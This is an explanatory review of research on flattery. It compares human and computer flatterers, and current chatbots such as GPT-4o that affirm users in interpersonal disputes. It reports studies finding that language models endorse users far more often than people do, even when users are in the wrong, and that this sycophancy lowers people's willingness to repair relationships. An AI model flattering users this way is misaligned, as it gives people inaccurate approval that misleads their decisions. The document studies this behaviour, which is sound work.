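An observer may think poorly of a flatterer partly out of envy of the praise, so a low opinion doesn't reliably show that the observer suspects the flatterer's motives. Observers probably envy praise from a chatbot less, because anyone can open the program and get the same compliment.

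### Flattery from a shop

Before their study of envious observers, the marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested flattery whose motive was plain to its target. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), participants read a department store leaflet that praised their sense of fashion. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that they overwhelmingly recognised it as flattery meant to sell them clothes. Every participant got the same leaflet, so its author could not have known how any of them dressed.

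Chan and Sengupta distinguished two attitudes that a person can hold at once. The explicit attitude is the opinion people form after considering the store's motive. The implicit attitude is the immediate good feeling that the compliment produces, without conscious control. To separate them, the researchers gave some participants only five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, and let others take as long as they liked. According to the university's account of the study, HKUST (2010), the hurried group rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably. People who had time corrected for the motive, but they still had the initial good feeling.

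In a second experiment, participants did a similar exercise and then chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for another store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose straight away, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later to choose.

If the two stores were otherwise about equally attractive, people with no preference would have split evenly. The 54% is close to that, so right after reading the leaflet, participants seem to have explained the compliment away, in the sense of the discounting principle, without turning against the store.

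Chan and Sengupta attribute the rise to 80% to the three-day delay, which they say made people's considered opinion harder to recall, so people chose based on the good feeling. Ordinary forgetting might also explain the rise, without two separate attitudes, if people remembered the store but not why they had distrusted its leaflet. Either way, their suspicion faded faster than the benefit to the store.

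In a third study, participants then read unfavourable facts about the store, such as high prices and a limited range of clothes. Their explicit attitudes became worse, but their implicit attitudes did not. Scientific American reports that implicit attitudes also predicted better than explicit ones whether people said they would shop at the store or join its club.

The researchers also tested whether the effect came from people's wish to feel good about themselves. Flattery had less effect on the implicit attitudes of participants who wrote about one of their own good qualities before reading the leaflet, and more effect on those who wrote about something they wanted to change in themselves. This suggests that the effect depends at least partly on the reader's needs at the time, not only on who wrote the compliment. If so, a worried business owner would be more open to flattery than a confident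 one, whether it came from her employee or from a chatbot.

The samples may have been small. Medical Economics reports that the research involved 55 students but doesn't specify which experiment they took part in. If the coupon experiment had 55 participants in two roughly equal groups, the 26-point difference would have a margin of error of about 24 points, so the true difference could be very large or almost zero. The department store result supports the claim that flattery can influence people even when they are suspicious of it, but it is weak evidence of how strong that influence is.

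The leaflet resembles a chatbot's praise more closely than an employee's compliment does, because it was printed text that served a company's interests and no person was there to deliver it. People still responded to it, so they do not seem to need a human flatterer present to react favourably. But participants knew that people at the store had written the words to win customers, and users may not think of a chatbot's reply that way.

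### Praise without a motive

The blog Right Attitudes (2020) describes a marketing study in which a sales clerk's flattery made customers trust the clerk less, both during the sale and after it. The researchers noted that customers distrusted a compliment even after the sale, when it could no longer influence the purchase. This suggests that suspicion of a motive is not the only problem with flattery. The researchers also found that the distrust arose without conscious reflection, whereas in Chan and Sengupta's experiments the unreflective reaction was favourable.

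The two results do not directly contradict each other, because a customer can distrust a clerk and still like the shop. The clerk was also present in person, and people may have learned from years of shopping to react to compliments from sales staff by habit. Users could develop a similar habit with chatbots and then distrust a chatbot's praise even though they saw nothing it could gain.

Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues (2023), in *Sincere praise and flattery*, gave the flatterer no motive. Students at Tohoku University in Japan lay in a brain scanner and searched for a letter T among rotated letters L. After each answer, one of three coloured face avatars appeared with feedback. The sincere avatar gave "Excellent! Nice" for a fast correct answer and "Excellent! But slow" for a slow one. The flattering avatar gave "Excellent! Nice" for every correct answer, however slow. The third displayed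 only a row of Xs. Participants had 90 practice trials to learn which avatar gave which feedback.

The students found the sincere avatar's feedback more reliable and more pleasing, and they liked that avatar better. The flattering avatar still did better than the row of Xs on all three points. The right nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, was also more active during sincere praise than during flattery. The brain evidence is modest, since Fujiwara and colleagues analysed only 31 people and found no such difference in the four other reward regions they examined or in a search of the whole brain.

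The questionnaire results are more relevant to the bakery owner. The flattering avatar had nothing to gain and used the same words as the sincere one, but the students valued its praise less because it did not depend on how well they had done. They evidently learned this from the pattern of praise, as the owner could with her three plans. It was easier for the students because they could tell roughly how fast they had been on each trial, whereas she may need a year to find out whether four branches were a good idea.

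Students who generally sought more praise had a weaker preference for the sincere avatar (a correlation of −0.42). Similarly, the people who most want praise from a chatbot may be the least bothered that it praises everything.

### What this means for comparing people with AI

People who suspect a human of flattery can think less of the speaker and still be influenced almost as much. If people in an experiment rate a chatbot as more sincere than a human who uses the same words, that alone would not show that the chatbot influences them more, because the human's flattery may also have worked despite the lower rating. It also matters when influence is measured, since someone who sees through an employee's flattery today but not a chatbot's may be equally inclined to follow either three days later.

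The comparison also has to keep the judge's role the same. If researchers ask the owner about her chatbot and a bystander about the employee, the employee will probably get a lower rating even if it makes no difference whether the flatterer is a person or an AI.

A difference between human and AI flatterers may be hard to detect even in a well-designed experiment. Flattery's average effect in Gordon's analysis was 0.31 standard deviations. If a visible motive halved that effect for a human flatterer but didn't change it for a chatbot, the two effects would differ by about 0.15 standard deviations. A study would need roughly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 30 people in each group, it would miss it about nine times in ten.

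## Experiments on flattering computers before chatbots

Researchers tested flattery from machines long before modern chatbots. They used scripted programs that could not hold a conversation. A typical program ran a quiz or a guessing game and displayed compliments the researchers had written in advance. Du and colleagues still cite these studies in their work on AI flattery.

### The guessing game

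Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested 41 people to find out whether flattery from a computer works and whether it has the same effects as flattery from a person. Nass (2010) describes the procedure in *Why I Study Computers to Uncover Social Strategies*. Participants played a version of Twenty Questions in which the computer "thought of" an animal and they asked ten yes-or-no questions before guessing what it was. The program did not reveal whether the guess was right, but commented on how effective the questions had been and then went on to another animal.

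Fogg and Nass divided the participants into three groups:

- **Sincere praise.** They told this group that the feedback was highly accurate and drew on years of research into how people ask questions.
- **Flattery.** They told this group that nobody had yet written the software for judging questions, so the comments would be random.
- **Generic feedback.** Fogg and Nass call this group's feedback generic. In Nass's later account, the group got no feedback and simply went on to the next animal after ten questions.

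The first two groups got identical compliments, such as "ingenious" and "clever", in every round and differed only in what they believed about the praise. Neither the "sincere" praise nor the flattery depended on how well participants performed.

Afterwards participants answered questions about their mood, their own performance, the game and the computer. Compared with the generic-feedback group, the flattered group felt better, thought they had played better, and had a higher opinion of the interaction and the computer. Their answers were similar to those of people who believed the praise was accurate. Nass adds that the flattered participants considered the computer just as smart, although they knew it had no means of evaluating them. When he asked these graduate students in computer science whether they had paid attention to its comments, they all said no, and one wrote that only an idiot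 would be influenced by such comments.

Each of the three groups had only about 14 people, so the difference between two groups had to reach roughly 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The average effect of human flattery in Gordon's analysis was 0.31. An experiment this small detects only large effects and is likely to overstate the ones it finds. It could also easily miss a real difference between sincere praise and flattery, so the similar answers in those two groups are weak evidence that people didn't care whether the praise was accurate.

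### Praise without merit or motive

Random comments carry no information about merit, so they should not change a player's view of her own skill. They also give her no reason to look for a motive, because nobody chose them to win her over. She could still suspect the people behind the program. Fogg (1998) argued in *Persuasive Computers* that computers can inherit intentions from the people behind them, and a wary player might have wondered why the random comments were always compliments.

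Because the computer had no apparent motive for flattering people, the experiment could not show whether seeing a motive makes flattery less effective. The closest human equivalent would be someone reading compliments from a shuffled pack of cards. The bakery owner might enjoy that, but we could not learn from her reaction how she takes praise from an employee who wants a promotion.

The result counts against the idea that praise pleases people only if somebody means it. The flattered players knew that nobody meant the praise, but they were still happier than the group that got generic feedback. The result partly conflicts with the Japanese brain-scanning study, in which students preferred the sincere avatar to the flattering one. But those students could compare the two avatars, whereas each player in the guessing game used only one computer and never learned whether a guess was right. The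 bakery owner's position is similar to the players' when she types in her plan.

Fogg and Nass's experiment had no human flatterer. Nass had first tried to persuade social scientists to study flattery with actors, but most told him it could not be done properly. An actor would have to use the same words, face and tone with every participant, however attractive or rude they were. A computer can do this easily, so Nass used one in place of a person. He and Fogg then compared their results with published psychological research on human flattery.

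Nass went on to argue that flattery from a person should work even better, because the target can persuade herself that the flatterer is sincere. But she can also suspect that the flatterer wants something, and the experiment had no equivalent of that suspicion. Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, object more generally that most studies of this kind differ from the original human research in participants, situation and procedure, so they cannot show how closely reactions to computers match reactions to people. To show that, a study needs two groups that use a computer and follow the same procedure, with only one group believing that a person is at the other end.

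### Experienced users responded more

In a 2004 experiment by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles, only participants with a lot of computer experience reacted to a flattering computer as people react to a flattering person, according to Johnson and Gardner's summary. These participants tended to believe what the computer told them, felt better for the praise and rated the computer's performance more favourably. Most people in an informal survey by the same researchers expected the opposite, that experienced users would be less inclined to treat computers like people because they should know best that a computer is only a tool.

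Johnson and Gardner explain this by suggesting that people who have done a task many times give it less conscious attention, so they are more likely to follow habits they learned with other people. If so, the bakery owner could become more open to a chatbot's praise as using it becomes routine. But the experimenters did not decide who had experience, and experienced users may already have liked or trusted computers more.

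### Belief or habit?

Nass and his colleagues argued that people respond socially to a computer out of unthinking habit, or "mindlessness", rather than because they sincerely think it is like a human or are responding to its programmer.

The programmer explanation resembles the prediction that people will suspect the company behind a chatbot. Johnson and Gardner report that Sundar and Nass found in 2000 that people behaved differently when they thought they were dealing with a programmer through the computer rather than with the computer itself. Participants in other studies mostly denied thinking of any human, which is some evidence that people do not think of a machine's makers unprompted. However, an unnamed programmer of laboratory software is easier to forget than a well-known company that charges a monthly subscription.

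Johnson and Gardner reject sincere belief as an explanation because the participants were mostly educated, experienced users who strongly denied that they would treat a computer socially. But these denials are weak evidence, because people may be embarrassed to admit that a machine's compliment pleased them, or may not have noticed that it did.

Lee (2010), in *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers*, ran two experiments to test whether people respond to a computer's flattery because they believe the computer is somehow human or out of unthinking habit. Xu, Chen and Huang (2022), in *Deep mind in social responses to technologies*, explain her reasoning. If belief is the cause, flattery should work better when the computer has more humanlike features. If habit is the cause, flattery should work better on people who think less analytically and on people who are distracted.

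In her first experiment, Lee gave some participants a computer with humanlike cartoon characters. These participants evaluated the computer more positively overall, but Xu and colleagues report that the characters did not strengthen the effect of flattery. Another experiment, *The more humanlike, the better* (2010), found that flattery had no more effect in recorded human speech than in synthetic speech. Both results count against the view that people respond to flattery because the computer seems human.

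The first experiment also did not support the habit explanation. Less analytical participants were less likely to accept the computer's suggestions when it flattered them, and more analytical participants showed no such tendency. If flattery works on people who don't think, the less analytical group should have been more likely to accept the suggestions.

In Lee's second experiment, participants found the flattering computer more socially attractive than one that made generic comments. They also became more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers. When they had to do another task at the same time, the suspicion and the dismissals disappeared. This fits Campbell and Kirmani's account of customers who are too busy to suspect a salesperson.

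The flattery increased liking but made people less likely to take the computer's answers, so a study that measured only one of these effects would have been misleading. Participants doubted the validity of the computer's claims, but they could have done so without any belief about its motives. They may have taken constant compliments as a sign of a badly made program, or applied to the computer what they had learned about human flatterers.

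Flattery from more recent software can have a similar double effect. In *When Flattery Backfires*, 167 people interacted with a company's AI agent that recommended products. The agent's flattery made it seem warmer but less authentic, and both impressions affected what people thought of the brand and whether they intended to buy.

### Later tests of the wider theory

Flattery was one of many topics in the research on computers as social actors. The usual method, as Johnson and Gardner describe it, was to take a finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and see whether the finding still held. It often did. Lee (2008) had a computer either praise people's performance in a trivia game or give them only factual feedback, and the results were consistent with those of Fogg and Nass. In *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* (Qu, Ling and colleagues,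 2015), animated classmates whispered positive or negative remarks while 26 students answered a virtual teacher's questions. The remarks changed the students' confidence and their opinion of the classmates, and even of the teacher, who stayed neutral.

This method can make it too easy to find that people respond to computers as they do to people, because research on people has produced mixed results. Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004), in *Criticism or Praise*, found that people who received written criticism from a computer reported higher ability and motivation, and saw the computer as more intelligent. Fogg and Nass found that praise raised people's view of their own performance. Both papers concluded that people had reacted to the computer as psychologists would expect them to react to a person.

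Some results fit the theory less well. Chiasson (2004), in *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children*, found that children responded positively to software whether or not it had the features that should matter under the theory. In earlier experiments by Nass and colleagues, people had trusted a computer more and followed it more closely when it was on their team. Johnson and Gardner (2005), in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, placed some of 60 students on a team with a computer and found no effect in the students as a whole. Among the 28 experienced users, those with a computer teammate thought its information was worse and moved further from its recommendations.

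Johnson and Gardner still read this as support for the theory. People sometimes reject a member who makes their group look bad, so the students may have treated the computer as an unwelcome teammate. That is possible, but if following a computer and rejecting it both count as treating it like a person, almost no result could contradict the theory. The split also left only about nine people in each condition.

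Experiments that compared a supposed person with a supposed computer mostly found that people reacted similarly to both, but more strongly to the person. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz had people hold a structured text conversation, and those who believed they were talking to a person put more effort into the relationship. Johnson and Gardner describe an experiment on humour in which people rated the two partners as equally funny, likeable and cooperative, but showed more amusement and made more sociable remarks when they believed the partner was human. If flattery works similarly, people could rate two flatterers the same on a questionnaire but behave differently towards them.

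In an experiment included in the same review, Jettmar and Nass reported in 2002 that people who were confident about a task did better when they thought a person was monitoring them and worse when they thought a computer was. The reverse was true for people with little confidence.

The dispute over habit has continued. Xu and colleagues analysed responses from 834 people about how much different technologies seemed like social beings and how trustworthy they were. They mapped the differences people perceived and concluded that habit explained the responses better than deliberate belief. They did not test flattery. They also cite work in which some people laughed when a robot greeted them like a human, which suggests that those people had noticed something odd.

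### How far the results apply to language models

The best-supported result of these studies is that people can enjoy reading a compliment even when no human author is present and they have no good reason to think it is accurate. That probably applies to language models too, since their praise is also text on a screen. It is less clear whether flattery makes people more likely to believe a model's advice. Fogg and Nass found that flattery raised people's opinion of the computer, but in Lee's second experiment, flattery made people trust the computer's answers less.

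A language model's praise also differs from a script's. The guessing game displayed stock adjectives that would have suited any question. A chatbot can mention the bakery's location and the owner's sourdough, so its praise seems to depend on the plan even when it would have praised any plan. Nobody tells the owner beforehand that the comments are random. She can also ask what is good about the idea and get reasons, whereas the players in 1997 could only read the compliment and go on to the next animal. Most of these differences should make a chatbot's flattery harder to dismiss, but they also give her more to check.

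If habit is the explanation, chatbots should provoke stronger social responses than the old programs, because they provide far more of the cues thought to trigger it, such as fluent language and replies that take account of earlier ones. But Lee's cartoon characters made the computer more appealing without making its flattery more effective, so more cues may not produce a stronger response. The case against people sincerely believing that a computer has a mind has also weakened. It seemed absurd that a graduate student in 1997 could believe this of a guessing game, but it is less absurd to wonder about a program that can discuss a loan. People who think a chatbot has a mind can also think it has motives.

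Recent studies of AI tend to look for differences between people's responses to machines and to humans, while the older work emphasised similarities. Lee's *Minding the source* (2024) addresses this tension. It criticises both the habit explanation and the machine heuristic, and proposes a theory intended to account for both sets of findings.

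## Experiments that change only the stated source

Researchers can test whether the source of flattery matters by showing everyone the same message and telling some readers that a person wrote it and others that an AI did. Language models make this easy because readers can believe that a person wrote a model's reply.

### One reply, two labels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with 801 people in the United States. They used four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided against the poster in each dispute, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. In one, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage, and the sister-in-law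 cries when she finds out. In another, a mother is furious because a rich relative has given her teenage daughter a Cartier ring and a designer purse.

Participants imagined that they were the poster and read one reply, without knowing the forum's verdict. Some read an affirming reply from GPT-4o, which in the pregnancy case said that they had handled the situation as cautiously as they could and should not feel guilty. Others read a critical reply that GPT-4o had reworked from the forum's arguments, in this case that the timing was inconsiderate and the news could have waited. Cheng and colleagues told participants that either another person or an AI system had written the reply. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and answered questions about their own behaviour and about the adviser.

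The table gives the effects in scale points. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Affirming rather than critical reply | Human rather than AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +1.55 | Not significant |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.04 | Not significant |
| Quality of the reply | +0.90 | +0.64 |
| Likelihood of asking this adviser again | +0.96 | +0.67 |
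| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.68 | +0.56 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.68 | +1.09 |

People who read the affirming reply felt more in the right (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.88) and were less willing to apologise or make amends (−1.36 to −0.71). Labelling the reply as coming from a person or an AI had no significant effect on either answer, or on how much the affirming reply changed them. But participants rated the supposed person more favourably than the AI on all four questions about the adviser. Cheng and colleagues conclude that scepticism about the AI did not protect people from its sycophancy.

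They cite earlier work with a similar split. Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and a 2024 paper by Aydin and Malle is subtitled "Persuasive but not trustworthy?"

Moral trust is the only outcome in the table for which the label mattered more than the reply. Participants rated whether the adviser is moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, and has integrity and goodwill. A reader who suspected self-interested flattery would probably give low marks for truthfulness and goodwill, so this scale is the closest in the table to a question about motive. It is still a poor substitute, because a participant who gives the AI a low mark for goodwill could think either that it is acting in its own interest or that it has no motives at all.

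These results fit the prediction that people value an AI's praise less, because nobody means it, but still treat it as evidence. They only partly fit the view that people treat computers like people, because participants followed the AI as they would a person but rated it lower.

### An adviser with nothing to gain

Cheng and colleagues described the human adviser only as another person, who would gain nothing by telling a stranger that he behaved well at Christmas. The bakery employee, by contrast, wants a promotion. Neither label in Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggested such a motive, so participants had no reason to discount the affirming reply more when they thought it came from a person.

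The label changed how much agency and experience people could attribute to the adviser, but it gave neither adviser an apparent motive to please them. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether people forgive a chatbot's flattery because it has nothing to gain. Testing that would require a human flatterer who has something to gain.

Participants could have imagined motives for the flattery, such as an AI company wanting loyal customers or a stranger online liking to be thanked. But Cheng and colleagues describe no questions about motive or perceived sycophancy. The experiment measured people's opinion of the speaker and the speaker's influence, which are two of the four things that might differ between the flatterers.

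A similar limit applies to the other human judgements in the research. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a letter about the article, explains that the people whose verdicts served as a baseline for the models had no personal stake in the dispute. People closer to the advice-seeker, such as the employee and most of the humans whose flattery we worry about, have a relationship and a reputation to protect. Whether they would agree more or less often than strangers is an open question.

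Participants were also only pretending to be the poster, which puts them somewhere between a target and an observer. They had less reason than a real target to want the affirming reply to be true. If wishful thinking makes targets lenient, the experiment may have understated how lenient people are towards both advisers.

Some participants may not have believed the label. The replies were formal and neutral, and regular ChatGPT users might have recognised that style in a reply labelled as written by a person. Such disbelief would shrink any difference between the labels. It can't have been widespread, though, because the label changed moral trust by more than a point.

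### How large a difference the experiment could have missed

The published intervals allow a rough estimate of how large an effect of the label the experiment could have missed.

The relevant quantity is the interaction between sycophancy and source, which is the difference between two differences. The first is how much more in the right people felt after an affirming reply than after a critical one when they thought a person had written it, and the second is the same comparison when they thought an AI had. Because the interaction depends on the averages of all four groups, its margin of error is larger than that of either difference alone.

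How much larger the interaction's margin of error is than the sycophancy coefficient's depends on how the researchers coded the conditions in their regression. With 0 and 1, the coefficient is the effect of sycophancy under one of the two labels, and the interaction's margin is √2, or about 1.4, times as large. With −½ and +½, the coefficient is the average effect across both labels, and the interaction's margin is twice as large.

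Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the full regression table for a companion experiment in a preprint with the same title. That experiment varied how human-like the reply sounded instead of its stated source. On the question about being in the right, the margin of error was 0.32 for sycophancy and about 0.45 for the interaction. The ratio between them is 1.4, so the conditions were almost certainly coded as 0 and 1. The source experiment probably used the same coding, because it had nearly the same number of participants (801, against 804) and nearly the same margin of error for sycophancy (0.335).

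The margin for the interaction with source is then about 0.335 × 1.41 = 0.47 points. The interaction itself can be estimated too:

- Across both labels, people who read the affirming reply felt 1.53 points more in the right on average.
- The coefficient of 1.55 is the effect under the reference label, probably the AI label.
- For the average to be 1.53, the effect under the other label must have been about 1.51.
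- The interaction is therefore about −0.04, with an interval from roughly −0.5 to +0.4.

On this estimate, the two labels produced almost the same effect in this sample. In the wider population, the effect of sycophancy from a person could still be about a third smaller than that of sycophancy from an AI, or over a quarter larger. The same method gives an interaction of about 0.02 for willingness to repair, with a margin of 0.46. Sycophancy had a smaller effect on willingness to repair, so the possible difference is proportionally larger. The effect of sycophancy from a person could be more than 40% weaker or stronger than that of sycophancy from an AI.

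If believing a person wrote the reply halved its effect, the experiment would have had about a 90% chance of detecting this in people's sense of being right and about a 60% chance in their willingness to repair. If it reduced the effect by a quarter, the chances would fall to about 36% and 20%. Correcting for the number of outcomes lowers all of these somewhat. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of source, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

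The lack of a neutral condition adds another uncertainty, because the 1.55-point difference between being told you were right and being told you were wrong combines the effects of approval and criticism. If a human label made approval less convincing and criticism more convincing by the same amount, the difference would stay the same, even though people would feel less in the right after either reply. Cheng and colleagues found no significant overall shift of this kind, but they could easily have missed one smaller than about half a point.

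With 0 and 1 coding, the human adviser's 1.09-point lead in moral trust compares a critical person with a critical AI. Cheng and colleagues report higher ratings for the human adviser in general, but this coefficient does not show the size of the lead when the reply was affirming, which is the case that matters for flattery. The lead could well be smaller there, because a stranger gains nothing by telling you that you behaved badly, and people may give that stranger particular credit for honesty.

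The coefficients also put a person who criticised participants about 0.4 points above an AI that affirmed them on moral trust (1.09 against 0.68), a difference roughly equal to the margin of error. The AI scored higher on the quality of its reply (0.90 against 0.64). Participants may have found the critical person more honest but still preferred the AI's answer.

### Perceived objectivity

The machine heuristic predicts that people will trust an AI's praise because they expect machines to be objective. Cheng and colleagues asked participants how objective the adviser seemed and how close it seemed to the poster. The affirming reply had a larger effect on participants who thought the adviser more objective, with interaction coefficients of 0.72 for feeling in the right and −0.52 for willingness to repair.

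Two effects of the AI label may have cancelled out. If the label made the adviser seem more objective, the adviser's approval would be more convincing, but lower trust would make it less convincing. The experiment could then find no overall difference even though people thought about the two advisers quite differently.

But nobody randomly assigned participants to see the adviser as objective. People who already thought they were right may have judged the adviser objective because it agreed with them, and their prior opinion would also have made them easier to convince. To test whether perceived objectivity itself makes people easier to convince, researchers would have to change it directly, for instance by telling some participants how often the adviser sides with the person asking.

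Some people call a flattering chatbot objective. Cheng and colleagues searched participants' written reflections for descriptions of the AI as objective, unbiased or neutral. They found such descriptions in 7% of reflections on a sycophantic AI, which took the user's side, and 8% of reflections on a critical AI, which opposed the user. The difference was not significant.

### Why the source should matter

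The same praise is weaker evidence when its source approves of almost everything. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 language models with human advisers on 3,027 general requests for advice. Among replies that clearly took a side, the models on average endorsed what the user had done or planned about 87% of the time, and the humans did so 39% of the time.

The models also endorsed people who were probably in the wrong. On 2,000 forum posts where the community had decided against the poster, they took the poster's side 51% of the time. If a poster thinks there is an even chance that he is in the right, and a model always endorses people who are in the right, its approval should raise his confidence to 1 / (1 + 0.51), or 66%. His confidence should rise less if the model sometimes criticises people who are in the right.

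The models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently. But a reader who knew how often these models approve would have given the affirming reply less weight under the AI label, even without considering motive. Participants did not detectably discount it. They may not have known the approval rate, and they could not have learned it from one reply.

### Telling people that the chatbot flatters

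*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether people resist a chatbot's flattery when they know it tends to flatter. The analysis covered 2,610 people, who each discussed a real quarrel from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. Each person sent the chatbot eight messages, then rated it and their own part in the quarrel.

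Every participant used the same sycophantic chatbot, and only a banner above the chat differed. One group saw no banner. A second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a warning that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The last group saw the same warning, plus a statement that this behavior has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

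The table compares each banner with no banner, in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the two measures of influence.

| Banner | Moral trust | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | No significant change | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | +0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy warning | −0.18 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Sycophancy warning with harms | −0.16 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

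The AI disclosure banner had no detectable effect on any measure, but this does not prove that people react to an AI as they do to a person. Participants who saw no banner almost certainly also knew that an AI was answering them, since nothing had led them to think it was a person and the survey questions referred to "the AI chatbot". In the experiment with the Reddit disputes, by contrast, half the participants believed that a person had written the reply.

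Both sycophancy warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals and competence, made it seem less objective, and made people less likely to say they would use it again. Neither significantly changed how right people felt or whether they intended to repair the relationship.

The warning with harms lowered trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being right by 0.09. Only the first change is statistically significant, and Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between what people think of an AI and how much it influences them. But the two changes are nearly the same size, so the gap is less clear than they suggest.

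Before collecting data, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth detecting. They would count a result as a null only if the interval ruled out an improvement that large. For willingness to repair, the AI disclosure and the warning with harms meet this standard. For people's sense of being right, the intervals for the two warnings extend to 0.19 and 0.20, so either warning could have a small but worthwhile effect.

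Even at the favourable end of its interval, a warning would remove less than a third of the effect of flattery. Cheng and colleagues measured that effect in an earlier experiment with the same kind of live chat, where a sycophantic chatbot made people feel 1.03 points (about 0.64 standard deviations) more in the right than a critical one did.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why a warning might change people's opinions of a chatbot but not its influence on them. One is that a warning affects people's considered view of the chatbot, while flattery works through feelings of being understood and cared for. Neither warning reduced those feelings, which supports this explanation. The explanation also fits Chan and Sengupta's finding that a store's compliment kept its appeal after readers had recognized it as insincere. Another is that people believe such warnings apply to other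 users.

A simpler reason is that users can't learn from the banner whether they are wrong. Someone who feels sure of her side of a quarrel can accept that the chatbot would agree with her even if she were wrong, and still believe that this time it agrees because she is right. Its approval should no longer make her more confident, but she may already have been confident. The bakery owner could read the warning, think less of the chatbot and still go ahead with the loan.

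The warnings described a pattern of agreement but did not mention a motive. A warning about motive would say something like "The company that makes this chatbot earns more when you come back." Ibrahim and colleagues did not test one, so their results cannot show whether people resist an AI's flattery more when they know who profits from it.

### Disclosure laws

Ibrahim and colleagues chose these banners partly because legislators are interested in them. They cite California's Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots, and New York's Senate Bill S9051B, on AI companion features considered unsafe for minors. They say that recent proposals on the social use of AI focus on a plain AI disclosure.

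Their experiment gives no evidence that such a disclosure protects people against flattery. But disclosure may have another purpose, such as keeping people from mistaking a chatbot for a person. The experiment couldn't test that, because its participants had no reason to make the mistake. Most of them were also between 25 and 44, while the proposals focus especially on minors, who might respond differently to a warning.

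### Labels and the feeling of being heard

Other research has found that an AI label does affect the person who reads the reply. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI can help people feel heard, but that an AI label reduces this effect. Rubin and colleagues also found that the label changed how people received an empathetic reply.

Most of the conflict with Cheng and colleagues disappears once we separate ratings from influence. Cheng and colleagues also found that the label mattered when people rated the adviser. It shifted ratings of moral trust by more than half a standard deviation and the other three ratings by about a third of one. Perceived empathy is a similar rating. It measures what people think of a reply, not whether they changed their minds about a quarrel or a business plan.

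Feeling heard is harder to classify because it is an experience of the person who receives the reply, rather than an opinion of the speaker or a belief about the quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found no reduction in the flattery's influence, although a label that spoils the feeling should reduce it if flattery works by making people feel good.

One explanation is that the affirming replies worked mainly as a verdict. A participant who asks whether he was in the wrong and reads that he wasn't has an answer, even if he finds little warmth in it.

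The reduction may also have been too small to detect. In a hypothetical case, if an AI label lowered the good feeling by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of good feeling added 0.3 standard deviations to a person's sense of being right, the label would reduce the flattery's influence by 0.09 standard deviations, or about 0.15 points. The experiment needed a difference of nearly 0.7 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A label could therefore make flattery less pleasant and slightly less influential without contradicting any of the results.

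Ibrahim and colleagues used questions from Yin and colleagues to measure how understood, validated and cared for people felt. Their AI disclosure did not change the answers, probably because participants knew they were talking to a chatbot and so did not feel that somebody had cared enough to write to them. People who believe that a person wrote a sympathetic reply can have that feeling, and they could lose it if told that the reply came from an AI.

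What people want from the conversation may also matter. Cheng and colleagues cite Rubin and colleagues for the finding that people prefer humans when they seek emotional engagement. An owner who wants to know whether four branches can cover their costs might give the same reply equal weight under either label. If she is frightened about the house and wants reassurance, she may find the reply less comforting when it is labelled as a chatbot's.

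### Varying source and motive together

Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Ibrahim and colleagues varied what the adviser stood to gain. In an experiment on motive, each owner would read the same praise, attributed to one of at least four sources: a loan adviser on a fixed salary, a loan adviser who earns a commission if the owner borrows, a chatbot run by a charity, or a chatbot run by a lender that profits from the loan.

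If people think only a person can flatter for gain, learning about the commission should make the human's praise less convincing, but learning about the lender's profit should not affect how convincing they find the chatbot's praise. If they hold the company responsible for what the chatbot says, praise from both should become less influential. The researchers would need to ask separately about the chatbot's motives and the company's, and also ask how sycophantic the praise seemed. They should measure influence again some days later, when any suspicion may have faded.

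A comparison group would be hard to design. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because readers often took neutral replies as mild approval. A reply that gave only facts about loans, without commenting on the plan, might avoid this problem.

Such an experiment would also have to be large. If a visible motive reduced the person's influence by 0.15 standard deviations but didn't affect the AI's, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, 5,600, is seven times as many people as in the experiment with the Reddit disputes.

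## Studies of whether people attribute motives to machines

People can excuse a chatbot's flattery as having no motive only if they see less self-interest in the chatbot than in a person who flatters. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested whether people see machines this way, but mostly with price offers, hiring decisions and mistakes rather than flattery. Many of the machines were robots or hiring algorithms, so the results apply to a chatbot's praise only by analogy.

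### Offers from people and machines

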